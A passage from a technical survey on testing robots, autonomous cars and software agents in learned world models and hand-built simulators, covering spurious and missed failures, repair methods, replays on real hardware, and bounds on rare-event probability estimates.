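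The world models also poorly predicted which part of a task goes wrong. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of reference runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, it failed at grasping in 6% of runs and at placing in 46%. An engineer relying on DreamDojo would probably work on placing, when most of the failures come from grasping. The world model that best tracked differences in success rate between policies had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference. For differences in where the policies failed, its correlation was only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for repeated reference runs.

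On LIBERO, spurious failures were a bigger problem. In a task that begins with grasping a can of soup, DreamDojo predicted that the first grasp would fail in 98% to 100% of runs, compared with reference rates of 18% to 36% for the three policies. In another task, turning a book by 10 degrees lowered the success rate from 100% to 70%, but three world models predicted 0% at both angles, which hid the failure boundary just as predicting success at both would have.

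The humanoid results look better. The best world models had errors of about 9 percentage points, and part of that may be chance, because two batches of 50 runs will differ by about 7 points on average if a type of failure really occurs in 30% of runs. But their accuracy on one task did not carry over well to the other. A world model called A2World ranked four policies' failure types fairly well for sweeping up trash, with a correlation of 0.51, but its correlation for collecting clothes was −0.21.

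All these failures were common. The humanoid policies succeeded in only 28% to 78% of runs. WorldFailBench therefore doesn't measure how well a world model reproduces failures that occur once in 100,000 runs. Such failures are even scarcer in training data.

### Repairing a world model with failed actions

Xu, Hu and colleagues tried to correct the optimism in existing world models. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration and changes the actions from some point onwards by different amounts. It then runs each altered sequence in the reference environment to see whether it fails. Finally, it trains the world model further on the failures, the altered sequences that still succeeded, and the model's original data.

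They applied this to Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses actions and predicts future images and a value between 0 and 1 for how well the task will go. They counted a value above 0.5 as a predicted success. The new training data was 242 failures and 580 successes from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal. The table compares CureWM with the same network trained for equally long on only the original data. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

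| Task group | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as failures | Chance of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99% → 99% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

On the Goal tasks, the repair removed more than half of the missed failures but raised the false alarms from 31% to 38%. It also helped somewhat on the Spatial and Object tasks, for which it had no altered demonstrations. On LIBERO-10, the network missed the smallest share of failures of the four task sets, but only because it predicted failure almost every time, both before and after the repair.

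The Goal result is also less certain than it looks. Three more networks trained with CureWM still predicted success for 38% to 43% of the failures. Most of the test demonstrations were also in the original training data. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations outside that data, and for those the rate of missed failures fell from 28% to 11%.

The repaired network reproduces about 70% of failures, the same share as in the base-rate example. But if it also predicted failure for 38% of successes in normal operation, p_M would be about 38% for a policy that really fails once in 10,000 scenarios. Only about one in 5,400 simulated failures would be real, so rerunning them would find failures less than twice as often as testing at random. The successes in the test came from altered actions, so false alarms may be less common in normal operation. Their rate would still have to be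 several hundred times lower to match the example's 1 in 1,000.

The physical tests used a Franka robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down, and Ctrl-World, a world model that predicts video. Xu, Hu and colleagues counted the prediction for a failing action sequence as success-like if an image network placed it closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Over two evaluations, 27 of 30 predictions were success-like after training on successes alone, and 10 of 30 were after CureWM.

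This measure exaggerates the optimism. In the first evaluation, it classified 13 of 15 predictions as success-like before the repair training and 6 afterwards. Human raters saw 8 successes before and none afterwards. The raters also judged five predictions from each model for successful actions. They recognised three as successes before the repair and all five afterwards, so there was no sign of more false alarms, but five is a very small sample. Repairing the model on the cup task did not help it with picking up cubes.

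### Defences and their side effects

A *likelihood penalty*, like the log-probability reward in adaptive stress testing, reduces spurious failures caused by bizarre inputs. In *PROWL* (2026), an adversary earns a reward whenever a world model predicts wrongly. With only a weak penalty for departing from a reference policy, the adversary swung the camera about twice as fast as it did under stronger penalties.

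The penalty cannot remove spurious failures that look ordinary. In the gust example with model errors, the most likely simulated failure is spurious even though the search uses the correct probabilities. The penalty can also make the search miss more failures if the base distribution gives too little probability to some behaviour, such as long lapses of attention by drivers, because the search will then avoid that behaviour.

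Restricting the search to regions covered by data has similar effects. Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range found in the training data. In the navigation task, this reduced the share of solved problems that the final plan lost from 52% to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16% because the search combined ordinary actions into sequences that the world model predicted wrongly.

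Valid starting conditions can cause large errors too. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched 12,016 permitted conditions in a block-pushing task for ones that a world model predicts badly. With 64 trials, their search found an error above a fixed threshold in 55% of runs, compared with 11% for random testing. They retested selected conditions with new random seeds, and the errors remained high. They also warn that a valid condition need not be common. Excluding everything outside the data from the search would avoid some spurious failures but would also miss every real failure outside the data.

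*Disagreement within an ensemble* lets the engineer choose between the two errors. Suppose she has two simulators, each with the error rates from the base-rate example, and they make mistakes independently.

| What counts as a failure | Real failures caught | Share of simulated failures that are real | p_M / p_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator shows it | 70% | 6.5% | 11 |
| Both simulators show it | 49% | 98% | 0.5 |
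| At least one of the two shows it | 91% | 4.4% | 21 |

Requiring both simulators to predict a failure almost eliminates spurious failures but misses half the real ones. Accepting a failure from either simulator misses few real failures but admits more spurious ones. In practice the simulators' mistakes will not be independent, because simulators trained on the same recordings lack the same failures. An ensemble of the simulators that Singh trained on a recording without falls could unanimously predict that the robot never falls.

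Disagreement among a single model's repeated predictions can also indicate where the model is unreliable. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on video from 200 control tasks and found that its errors concentrate where training data are sparse. On 9,000 held-out sequences, the error rose with three warning signals, including how much the predictions differ when they start from different random noise.

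Such signals may fail when a search chooses the plans. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for detecting unusual predictions, and the best had only a 63% chance of rating a randomly chosen failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Hansen and Wang tested recorded sequences, whereas Tian and colleagues tested plans that a search had selected because their predicted outcomes looked good.

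Tian and colleagues had more success with a check inside the search. A small network infers which actions would produce the predicted states, and the search penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised the success rate in the navigation task from 39% to 76%. In a search for failures, the same check might hide real ones, because the motion also doesn't match the commands when a car skids or a gripper loses its object.

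*Learned priors over scenarios*, such as encounter models or networks that imitate human drivers, prevent spurious failures in which other vehicles do impossible things. They also give too little probability to behaviour missing from their training recordings, so the search misses failures that involve it. They do not correct errors in how the simulator responds once a scenario begins.

Adding failure data is the most direct remedy for missed failures. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a world model often showed robots completing a task after a failed grasp. Based on a line fitted to its results, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would have a predicted rate of about 18%. Further training on altered actions cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and left hardly any overall bias towards success or failure.

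The effect of adding failures to the data depends on how they were produced. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared 140 failures from altered demonstrations with 140 that occurred when the policy ran normally. The altered demonstrations increased the average gap in predicted value between successes and failures to 0.124. With the ordinary failures, the gap was only 0.014, and the network predicted lower values for both successes and failures. Labelling every altered sequence as a failure without running it also made the predicted values for successes too low. Adding failures can therefore replace missed failures with false alarms unless the data also include similar actions that succeed.

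Some world models, such as Cosmos Policy, also generate the robot's actions, so retraining them changes the policy. In one experiment, adding failure data reduced the policy's success at opening a drawer from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. An engineer testing such a policy needs to keep the original for the test and retrain only a copy used as the simulator.

Generating the missing failures with a world model takes less work than recording them. Santhosh and colleagues did this by transferring the robot's motion from recorded failures into scenes from successful runs. They selected 75 generated clips that showed a failure, and 69 of these showed the intended one. A failure detector trained with these clips caught 33 of 36 real failures, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real data alone. This is good evidence for using the clips to train detectors. The clips are riskier as training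 data for a simulator, because the world model generates what happens after the transferred motion, and any mistakes it makes become part of the training data.

Hansen and Wang instead use their warning signals to choose what to record next. They roll out candidate action sequences in the world model, pick the one with the highest predicted error, run it in the original environment, and train on the result. With only 50 recorded runs, their model adapted to environments absent from its earlier training data. This approach can reduce both spurious and missed failures, because the new recordings show what happens where the model is unreliable. It can still miss a failure if the model's prediction is wrong but all the warning signals are low.

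## Do failures found in simulation recur on real systems?

Most of the checks described so far replayed simulated failures in another simulator. Fewer studies have replayed them on a physical car or robot, and much of that evidence concerns hand-built simulators. Such a study can measure *precision*, the share of simulated failures that recur in the reference environment, and *recall*, the share of the reference environment's failures that also occur in the simulator.

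### How the two numbers relate to a failure probability

Suppose an engineer draws scenarios from the base distribution and runs each one in the simulator and in reality. The probability that a scenario fails in both is p_M times the precision, and it is also p_R times the recall. So

p_R = p_M × precision / recall.

In the base-rate example from the previous section, p_M was 107 in 100,000, the precision was 6.5% and the recall was 70%. The formula gives the correct p_R of 10 in 100,000.

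Bias in a simulator's failure rate limits its precision or recall. If failures are twice as common in the simulator as in reality, precision is at most 50%, because recall cannot exceed 100%. If they are half as common, recall is at most 50%.

A search picks scenarios for being dangerous, so precision and recall are no longer linked to p and describe only the scenarios tested. Recall is also harder to measure, because the engineer has to replay simulated successes. DreamTest's confirmations, such as the 14.5 new failures in 50 parking runs, therefore give some evidence about precision but none about recall.

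### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison between simulation and a real car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and ran the open-source driving software Apollo in it, using a hand-built simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian starts, how far she walks before stopping, and how long she hesitates.

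Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe, meaning the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests to repeat on the real track, using a Lincoln sedan and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
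| Safe, with only safe tests nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The precision is five out of eight, or 62.5%, and one of the five was a collision. With eight runs, the true figure could plausibly be from about 25% to 90%. The runs also cover only one of the two groups of simulated failures. The other group involved long delays before the pedestrian set off, which were harder to stage with the track equipment.

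Five of the six unsafe track runs came from tests that were also unsafe in simulation, a recall of 83% among the tests run on the track. Recall over all the simulated tests could be much lower, because those unsafe in simulation made up only 2% of the total but got a third of the track runs. It would be just 16% if the 15 other runs were typical of the remaining 98%, but ten of them came from tests chosen for being close to failure. If such borderline tests make up 5% of the total, and the clearly safe ones never fail on the track, recall is 71%. The track results aren't enough to distinguish between these cases.

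The real car did not repeat its failures reliably either. One of the two simulated failures was unsafe in two of its four track runs, and the other in three of four. An engineer who saw one unsafe run and predicted that another run of the same test would also be unsafe would be right only 53% of the time. On this small sample, the simulator predicted a track failure about as well as another track run did. A precision below 100% can therefore result from randomness in the outcome rather than an error in the simulator. To tell which, an engineer has to repeat each test several times both in simulation and on the track and compare the failure rates.

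Fremont and colleagues list several sources of disagreement:

- GPS error can put the real car in a slightly different starting position.
- An operator had to trigger the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied.
- The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and the simulated images differed from real ones.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator, which changed its timing.

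To remove the timing error, Fremont and colleagues recorded the dummy's movements in four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. They conclude that the simulator was good enough to find useful track tests but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

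They also diagnosed the six unsafe track runs from Apollo's logs. In four, the planning software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking her. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. The sixth ended in a collision after Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A replay can have the same outcome as the simulation but a different cause, so a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to diagnose the simulated failures too.

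All this took a lot of work. Eight people spent four hours setting up the scenario and another four completing about 25 runs.

### A robot with altered camera images

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, October 2026) tested more failures, again with a hand-built simulator. The system tested was a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track. A neural network turns the robot's camera image directly into speed and steering commands.

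Sohail and colleagues' search places up to ten small circles of random noise on the camera image, altering less than 10% of it. It looks for patterns that change the steering a lot while altering few pixels. The search is guided by *integrated gradients*, an explanation method that scores how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. They added up these scores over 51 representative images, and the search places noise mostly where the total is high. In simulation, a median of 70% of the patterns from each guided search made the robot leave the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search.

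They selected 60 of the 600 patterns to run on the physical robot, and half of those 60 had caused a failure in simulation. Each selected pattern ran once on the robot and twice in the simulator, which gives 120 comparisons.

| | Robot left the track | Robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

Precision is 95% (58 of 61) and recall is 67% (58 of 86). Sohail and colleagues describe the 28 missed failures as 28 perturbations, but each pattern appears twice in the table, so between 14 and 28 distinct patterns looked harmless in at least one simulation and failed on the robot.

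Of these 60 patterns, 43 drove the physical robot off the track, so predicting failure every time would have had a precision of 72%. The simulator's failure predictions had a precision of 95%, which makes them useful for choosing what to run on the robot. A simulated success was much less informative, because the robot failed in 47% of those comparisons.

The recall of 67% depends on how the researchers chose the sample, so an engineer could not apply it to normal operation. In the full set, where about 70% of the patterns failed in simulation, the same rates would give a recall of 82%. If only 1% failed in simulation, the recall would be 2%, because almost all the real failures would be patterns that succeeded in simulation.

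Differences between the tracks, rather than flaws in the simulator, may explain some of the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Noise that the robot survives on a straight could push it off the track in a bend. Sohail and colleagues deliberately used different tracks to see whether the patterns work on more than one layout, but this makes it impossible to separate the effect of the track from that of sensor noise, friction or lighting.

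They also compared the severity of failures, measured by how quickly the robot failed. Patterns that caused early failures in simulation tended to cause early failures on the physical robot, with a correlation of 0.617. The physical failures generally came sooner, which they attribute to the tighter track. They report a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the result of treating all 58 comparisons as independent. But they name only 27 patterns that failed in both environments, and with 27 independent points the p-value would be about 0.0006. That is still strong evidence of a correlation, but the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

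### Legged robots in industry

Companies that use such searches do not necessarily measure either number. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a search tool built for testing drones to the ANYmal D, the four-legged robot from Singh's audit. In a hand-built simulator, the tool moves, resizes and rotates obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible. One experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of the resulting tests, and a newer one completed 71.2% of them.

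That comparison favours the newer algorithm, because the search had chosen the tests to make the older one fail. Khatiri and colleagues therefore also generated tests against the newer algorithm. The robot's manufacturer, ANYbotics, then used the tool for six months, and eight of its engineers said in a survey that it found weaknesses manual testing had missed. Simulated success rates and engineers' opinions are reasonable evidence that a tool is useful, but neither shows how many of the failures it finds recur on the robot.

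The original drone tool can also start from the log of a real flight and adjust the simulated obstacles until the simulator reproduces the flight. Applying this method to a collection of real failures would help measure recall directly, without replaying thousands of simulated successes. Khatiri and colleagues left it for future work on the ANYmal.

### From one simulator to another

Replaying failures in a second simulator puts no hardware at risk, so researchers can replay hundreds of them. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this with two commercial, hand-built driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, and defined a failure as a collision or near miss in which the system does not detect the pedestrian. They used the same search to find 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator,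 then ran each set in the other.

| Scenarios found in | Rerun in | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 78 of 116 (67%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 212 of 212 (100%) |

Both rows use the same two simulators, warning system and search method, yet precision is 34% in one and 90% in the other. The agreement between two simulators therefore depends on which one the search ran in.

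Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, they came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. Searches tend to collect spurious failures like these, for the reasons given in the previous section. They appeared here even though Borg and colleagues had simplified the scene to a straight road with one pedestrian and no buildings. The pedestrians still looked different. The one in PreScan was a man swinging his arms, and the one in Pro-SiVIC was a woman pumping hers like a sprinter.

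Every scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more was a failure in both PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A developer could act on that general finding with more confidence than on any individual scenario.

Agreement can be far worse when one simulator is much simpler than the other. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) paired fast simulators with slow, detailed ones, all hand-built, for two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. For example, the fast simulator for Autoware Mini gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles, while the slow one makes it detect them by simulated lidar. Over 592 scenarios, the fast simulators had 6.5% precision and 11.3% recall for Autoware Mini, and 9.3% precision and 25.4% recall for FrenetiX.

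These figures do not fit the rest of the results. They imply more spurious failures than missed ones, but the text describes missed failures as much more frequent, and the overall agreement rates match only if the two systems' names are swapped. However these inconsistencies are resolved, at most about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also appeared in the other. Overall agreement was much higher, at 62% for one system and 79% for the other, because most scenarios were safe in both simulators.

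Searching only the fast simulator could be a waste of time. In a scenario where another car cuts in front of the tested one, 3,675 tests in the fast simulator led to no failures that the slow simulator confirmed. In the same time, a search in the slow simulator ran 1,920 tests and found 772 failures.

SimFusion uses both simulators. It first runs a sample of scenarios in each and trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two will agree. During the search, a scenario goes to the fast simulator only if the classifier's score for agreement is above 0.8. In the cut-in scenario, this raised the number of confirmed failures from 772 to 1,064. Across the three scenarios tested, the average increase was 2.1-fold.

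Even with the classifier, the method missed some failures. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the slow one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. In principle, an engineer could use the same method to divide tests between a world model and the original system. This would help her find failures, but she couldn't count the tests sent to the world model as passed.

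Another option is to search for scenarios in which the system fails in several simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, did this for three lane-keeping systems, using pairs of hand-built simulators. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all three of their simulators. When they searched a single simulator, 47% of the failures they found were valid, compared with 65% when they searched two separately and merged the results, and 70% when they searched two jointly. The merging method comes from *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which found that two simulators combined predicted failures in a third, a digital twin of the car, better than either did alone.

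A failure that appears in all three simulators is a better candidate for a track test. But as with the ensembles in the previous section, requiring agreement discards some real failures and doesn't rule out an error that all three simulators share.

### Generative simulators and physical robots

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* has the most extensive hardware comparison for a learned simulator among these studies, with more than 1,600 trials on a two-armed robot. Success rates in the generated videos ranked eight policies accurately but were lower than on the real robot.

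Both can be true because of how the ranking measure is defined. For each policy, *mean maximum rank violation* takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all the policies. A score of 0 means that the whole ranking is right. The second measure was the ordinary correlation between the predicted and real success rates.

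Suppose four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, and in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated ones. The rank violation is 0 and the correlation is 1, both perfect scores. But the best policy fails in 60% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones, so the simulator overestimates its failure probability by a factor of three.

The ranking measure also barely reflects rare failures. If one policy fails once in 10,000 trials and another once in 100,000, their success rates differ by 0.00009. A simulator that ranked them in the wrong order would still have a rank violation of at most 0.00009, which looks excellent. An engineer can therefore rely on such a score to choose between two mediocre policies, but not between two nearly perfect ones.

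Since the real and simulated trials used the same scenes and instructions, the low success rates also show that some of the simulated failures were spurious. The number depends on the simulator's recall, because the more real failures it missed, the more spurious ones it must have produced to give the same success rates.

Choromanski and colleagues then tested conditions unlike those in the training data. An image-editing model changed a photograph by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. A version of Veo filled in the views from the robot's other three cameras, and the policies ran in the generated video. The team rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table as closely as they could and ran the policies there.

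For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation with the real success rates was 0.86, though a correlation over so few conditions is weak evidence. The predicted success rates were again too low. The simulator also ranked five policies fairly well within each type of change, except for unfamiliar objects, where all five did so badly that they differed little.

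The videos suggested why many of the failures with unfamiliar objects happened. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, which was in its training data. Developers can use such diagnoses to decide what training data to collect. But the world models in WorldFailBench often placed failures in the wrong part of a task, which is a reason to check a diagnosis on the robot first.

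### Searching for unsafe behaviour

The same team used Veo to look for actions that could hurt someone or break something. They generated pairs of an image and a request, then filtered them with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A pair passed only if the scene contained a hazard, the situation was ambiguous, and judging what was safe required both the image and the request. For example, a request to pick up "the bottle" is ambiguous when there are several bottles and one is dangerous. The team left out obviously unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter could block those without simulation.

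They then ran the policy in generated video of each scene and looked for dangerous behaviour. They show examples that they later reproduced on the real robot. This is direct evidence that searching a learned simulator can find real failures, and finding them in video first put nobody at risk. But a few successful examples are not enough to estimate precision. The team would have to replay every simulated failure, or a random sample, on the robot and count the ones that did not recur. To estimate recall, they would also have to replay some apparently safe scenes.

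*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) runs the policy only in ordinary conditions and uses an anomaly detector to predict how well it would perform in altered ones. The detector's threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms. In the simplest version, an engineer computes anomaly scores for 99 ordinary observations, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the 95th as the threshold. A new ordinary observation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%.

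This guarantee applies to false alarms on ordinary observations. It does not limit the number of real failures the detector misses, and the policy doesn't necessarily fail in unusual scenes. Measuring the precision and recall of the predictions requires real trials in the changed conditions.

### Software agents

Simulators for software agents can also be learned. In ToolEmu (2023), a language model generates the responses of the tools that an agent uses, and an adversarial version steers those responses towards failure. People can read the record of a simulated failure and judge whether it is realistic, but their judgement only estimates the precision. The direct test is to set up the real tool in the same state and run the agent again. A failure that depended on a file the real tool would never have returned will not recur. These replays need no robot or track, and an engineer can restore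 an isolated copy of the software after each run. Both the simulated failures and a random sample of the simulated successes could therefore be repeated many times.

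## Can a small probability computed in a learned simulator be right?

Replaying a failure shows whether one scenario ends as the simulator predicted. A failure probability also depends on how often such scenarios occur, and a simulator can get that frequency badly wrong even when it predicts almost every step well.

### How accurate must each step be?

The *total-variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If one gives an event 30% and the other gives it 32%, the distance is at least 2%. Suppose that in every state, the simulator's distribution for the next state is within a distance e of the true one, and that the starting states are right. Over a rollout of T steps,

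|p_M − p_R| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ ≤ Te.

Lobel and Parr (2024) prove this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking the overlap between the two distributions. If the distance between them is e, they share 1 − e of their probability. Each step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap, so at least (1 − e)ᵀ remains after T steps, and p_M and p_R can differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ.

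If p_R is 1 in 100,000, estimating it to within 10% means an error of at most 1 in a million. Guaranteeing this over 200 steps requires e to be at most 5 in a billion.

Lobel and Parr also show that the bound cannot be improved. In their example, one system stays in a good state forever, while the other has a small chance at every step of entering a bad state permanently. For a robot, the bad state might be a jammed motor. If a motor jams with probability 5 in 100 million per step and the policy then always fails, jams alone cause about 1 failure in 100,000 rollouts of 200 steps. A simulator that leaves out jams predicts 99.999995% of steps correctly but misses all of these failures. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training simulators differently, since a sharper analysis cannot help.

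The simulator doesn't need this accuracy everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that averages the distance over the states the policy visits in the model, so errors in states it never reaches don't count. But the average must still be tiny, and recordings can hardly confirm it. At 50 steps per second, the rate of the ANYmal world model, an event with a probability of 5 in a billion per step happens about once in 46 days of continuous operation, while the recording that came with that model lasts 200 seconds.

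This bound covers the worst case. A simulator that misses the target of 5 in a billion may still give the right p, but the bound can't guarantee it.

### A small error in the spread

As the reweighted gust example showed, failures become more than five times as likely if the standard deviation of the gusts is 1.1 instead of 1. But it is hard to detect with ordinary data that a simulator uses 1 when the true value is 1.1. The total-variation distance between the two distributions is about 4.6%, so the failure probability can be off by at most 4.6 percentage points, but this bound is a thousand times larger than the actual error.

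| Gusts | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | 68% | 64% | 0.9 |
| Above 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| Above 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 2.4 |
| Above 4.265 (failure) | 0.0010% | 0.0053% | 5.3 |

Running the policy 1,000 times in reality would almost certainly not reveal the error, because the chance of seeing no failure is 99% if the simulator is right and 95% if it is wrong. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of whether recorded gusts follow the simulator's distribution, would also usually miss the difference with 1,000 gusts.

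Comparing the standard deviations directly works better. With 200 independent gusts, the estimated standard deviation has an error of about 5%, so a discrepancy of 10% starts to be detectable. Estimating p to within 10% would take about 20,000 independent gusts, because a 1% error in the standard deviation changes p by about 19%. The engineer would need even more if she recorded them in quick succession, since neighbouring gusts resemble each other.

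That is still far fewer than the ten million she would need if she counted failures directly. She needs fewer because she assumes that the normal distribution remains correct out to 4.265. Her 20,000 gusts can't confirm this assumption, because a sample of that size contains on average only 0.2 gusts that strong.

### When the log is missing the tail

The *tail* of a distribution is the part far from its centre. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast as the values grow. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, often as a power law, where doubling the size of an extreme value divides its probability by a fixed factor.

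In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) study what happens when recordings contain no examples of the tail. In their problem, a failure occurs when the sum of n independent disturbances exceeds a threshold. They cut off each disturbance's distribution at a maximum, such as the largest recorded value, and examine how much of p remains.

With light tails, failures usually come from many moderately large disturbances. In the fifty-gust example, where gusts in failing runs average only about 0.6, cutting off the strongest 0.1% of gusts lowers p by about a quarter. With heavy tails, a single huge disturbance usually causes the failure, and the cut removes it. When Huang and colleagues removed the top 0.1% from two heavy-tailed distributions, in problems where p was about 1 in 100,000, the estimates were almost 100% too low.

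Their theorems state this precisely for large n, with a threshold that grows in proportion to n. For light tails, the cutoff only has to grow with the logarithm of n for the relative error to vanish. For power-law tails, even a cutoff that grows slightly more slowly than n leaves out almost all of p.

They also derive rough guides to how much data is needed, which they caution are not fully rigorous. With n = 200 disturbances per rollout and a p of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives about 1,200 recorded values if the disturbances follow an exponential distribution, and more than n/p, or 20 million, if they follow a power law.

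Resampling the data doesn't reliably show how far off an estimate of p may be. The *bootstrap* draws many new data sets from the recorded one, with repetition, and uses the variation among the resulting estimates as an error range. The new data sets can contain only values already in the recorded one. For a normal distribution, the 95% ranges contained the true p more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 recorded values, though with so few values the ranges were about 10,000 times as wide as p. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the ranges usually missed the true p unless there were about ten million recorded values.

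Fitting a curve to the tail helps, but it can produce narrow error ranges around a wrong answer. In one experiment, researchers fitted a standard tail formula, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the largest 5% of values. With one fitting method, the error ranges contained the true p in 87% of trials with 10,000 values, 30% with 100,000 and none with a million. The formula was slightly wrong for the data, so adding data narrowed the ranges without correcting the error. The researchers recommend testing for a heavy tail first. If there is one, the engineer should collect well over n/p values or accept that her estimate may be much too low.

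For a simulator fitted to logs, the result depends on how the policy fails. A drone that slowly drifts off course under many ordinary gusts is close to the light-tailed case, and a log of moderate length may be enough. But the theory assumes independent disturbances that add up, whereas a driver's lapse of attention lasts for many steps, and one long lapse can cause a crash by itself. The light-tailed result also needs many disturbances per rollout. With a single gust per rollout, a simulator that replays 1,000 recorded gusts will usually contain none above 4.265 and give a p_M of zero, even though the gusts are normally distributed.

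Many learned simulators draw values from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are predicted by a network. The programmer's choice of distribution determines the tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, compared such predictions with recorded accelerations from several countries. Accelerations more than five predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean were on average about 71,000 times as common as the normal distribution implies. A power law with two fitted parameters came much closer to the recorded frequencies.

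Heavy tails are probably not the only reason. A factor of 71,000 means that about 4% of accelerations were more than five predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean. In any distribution, at most 4% of values can be more than five standard deviations from the mean, but the power law fitted to one data set implies 21%. The network's predicted means or standard deviations must therefore have been substantially wrong for some of the data. An engineer using this network would have to deal with misjudged spread as well as heavy tails.

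### Errors near the failure threshold

Reliability engineers have studied a related problem, in which an approximate model gives each scenario a slightly wrong safety score. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2021), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, start from a simple observation. If the score is never wrong by more than δ, the model can mistake success for failure, or failure for success, only when the true score is within δ of the threshold γ. So

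|p_M − p_R| ≤ P(γ − δ < f(X) ≤ γ + δ).

In the gust example, a score error of at most 0.01 guarantees that p_M is within about 9% of p_R. If failures were 100,000 times rarer, at 1 in 10 billion, the same score error would still guarantee agreement within about 13%. The total-variation bound would require a simulator 100,000 times more accurate for the rarer event. An imperfect model can therefore give accurate small probabilities, provided that its errors are small in every scenario near the threshold.

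Wagner and colleagues prove a similar result for certain physical equations that engineers solve on a grid. The error in p is at most the product of a constant, the grid error and the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d, where d is the distance from the origin to the most likely failure. The proof assumes a sufficiently fine grid, normally distributed inputs and a convex failure region.

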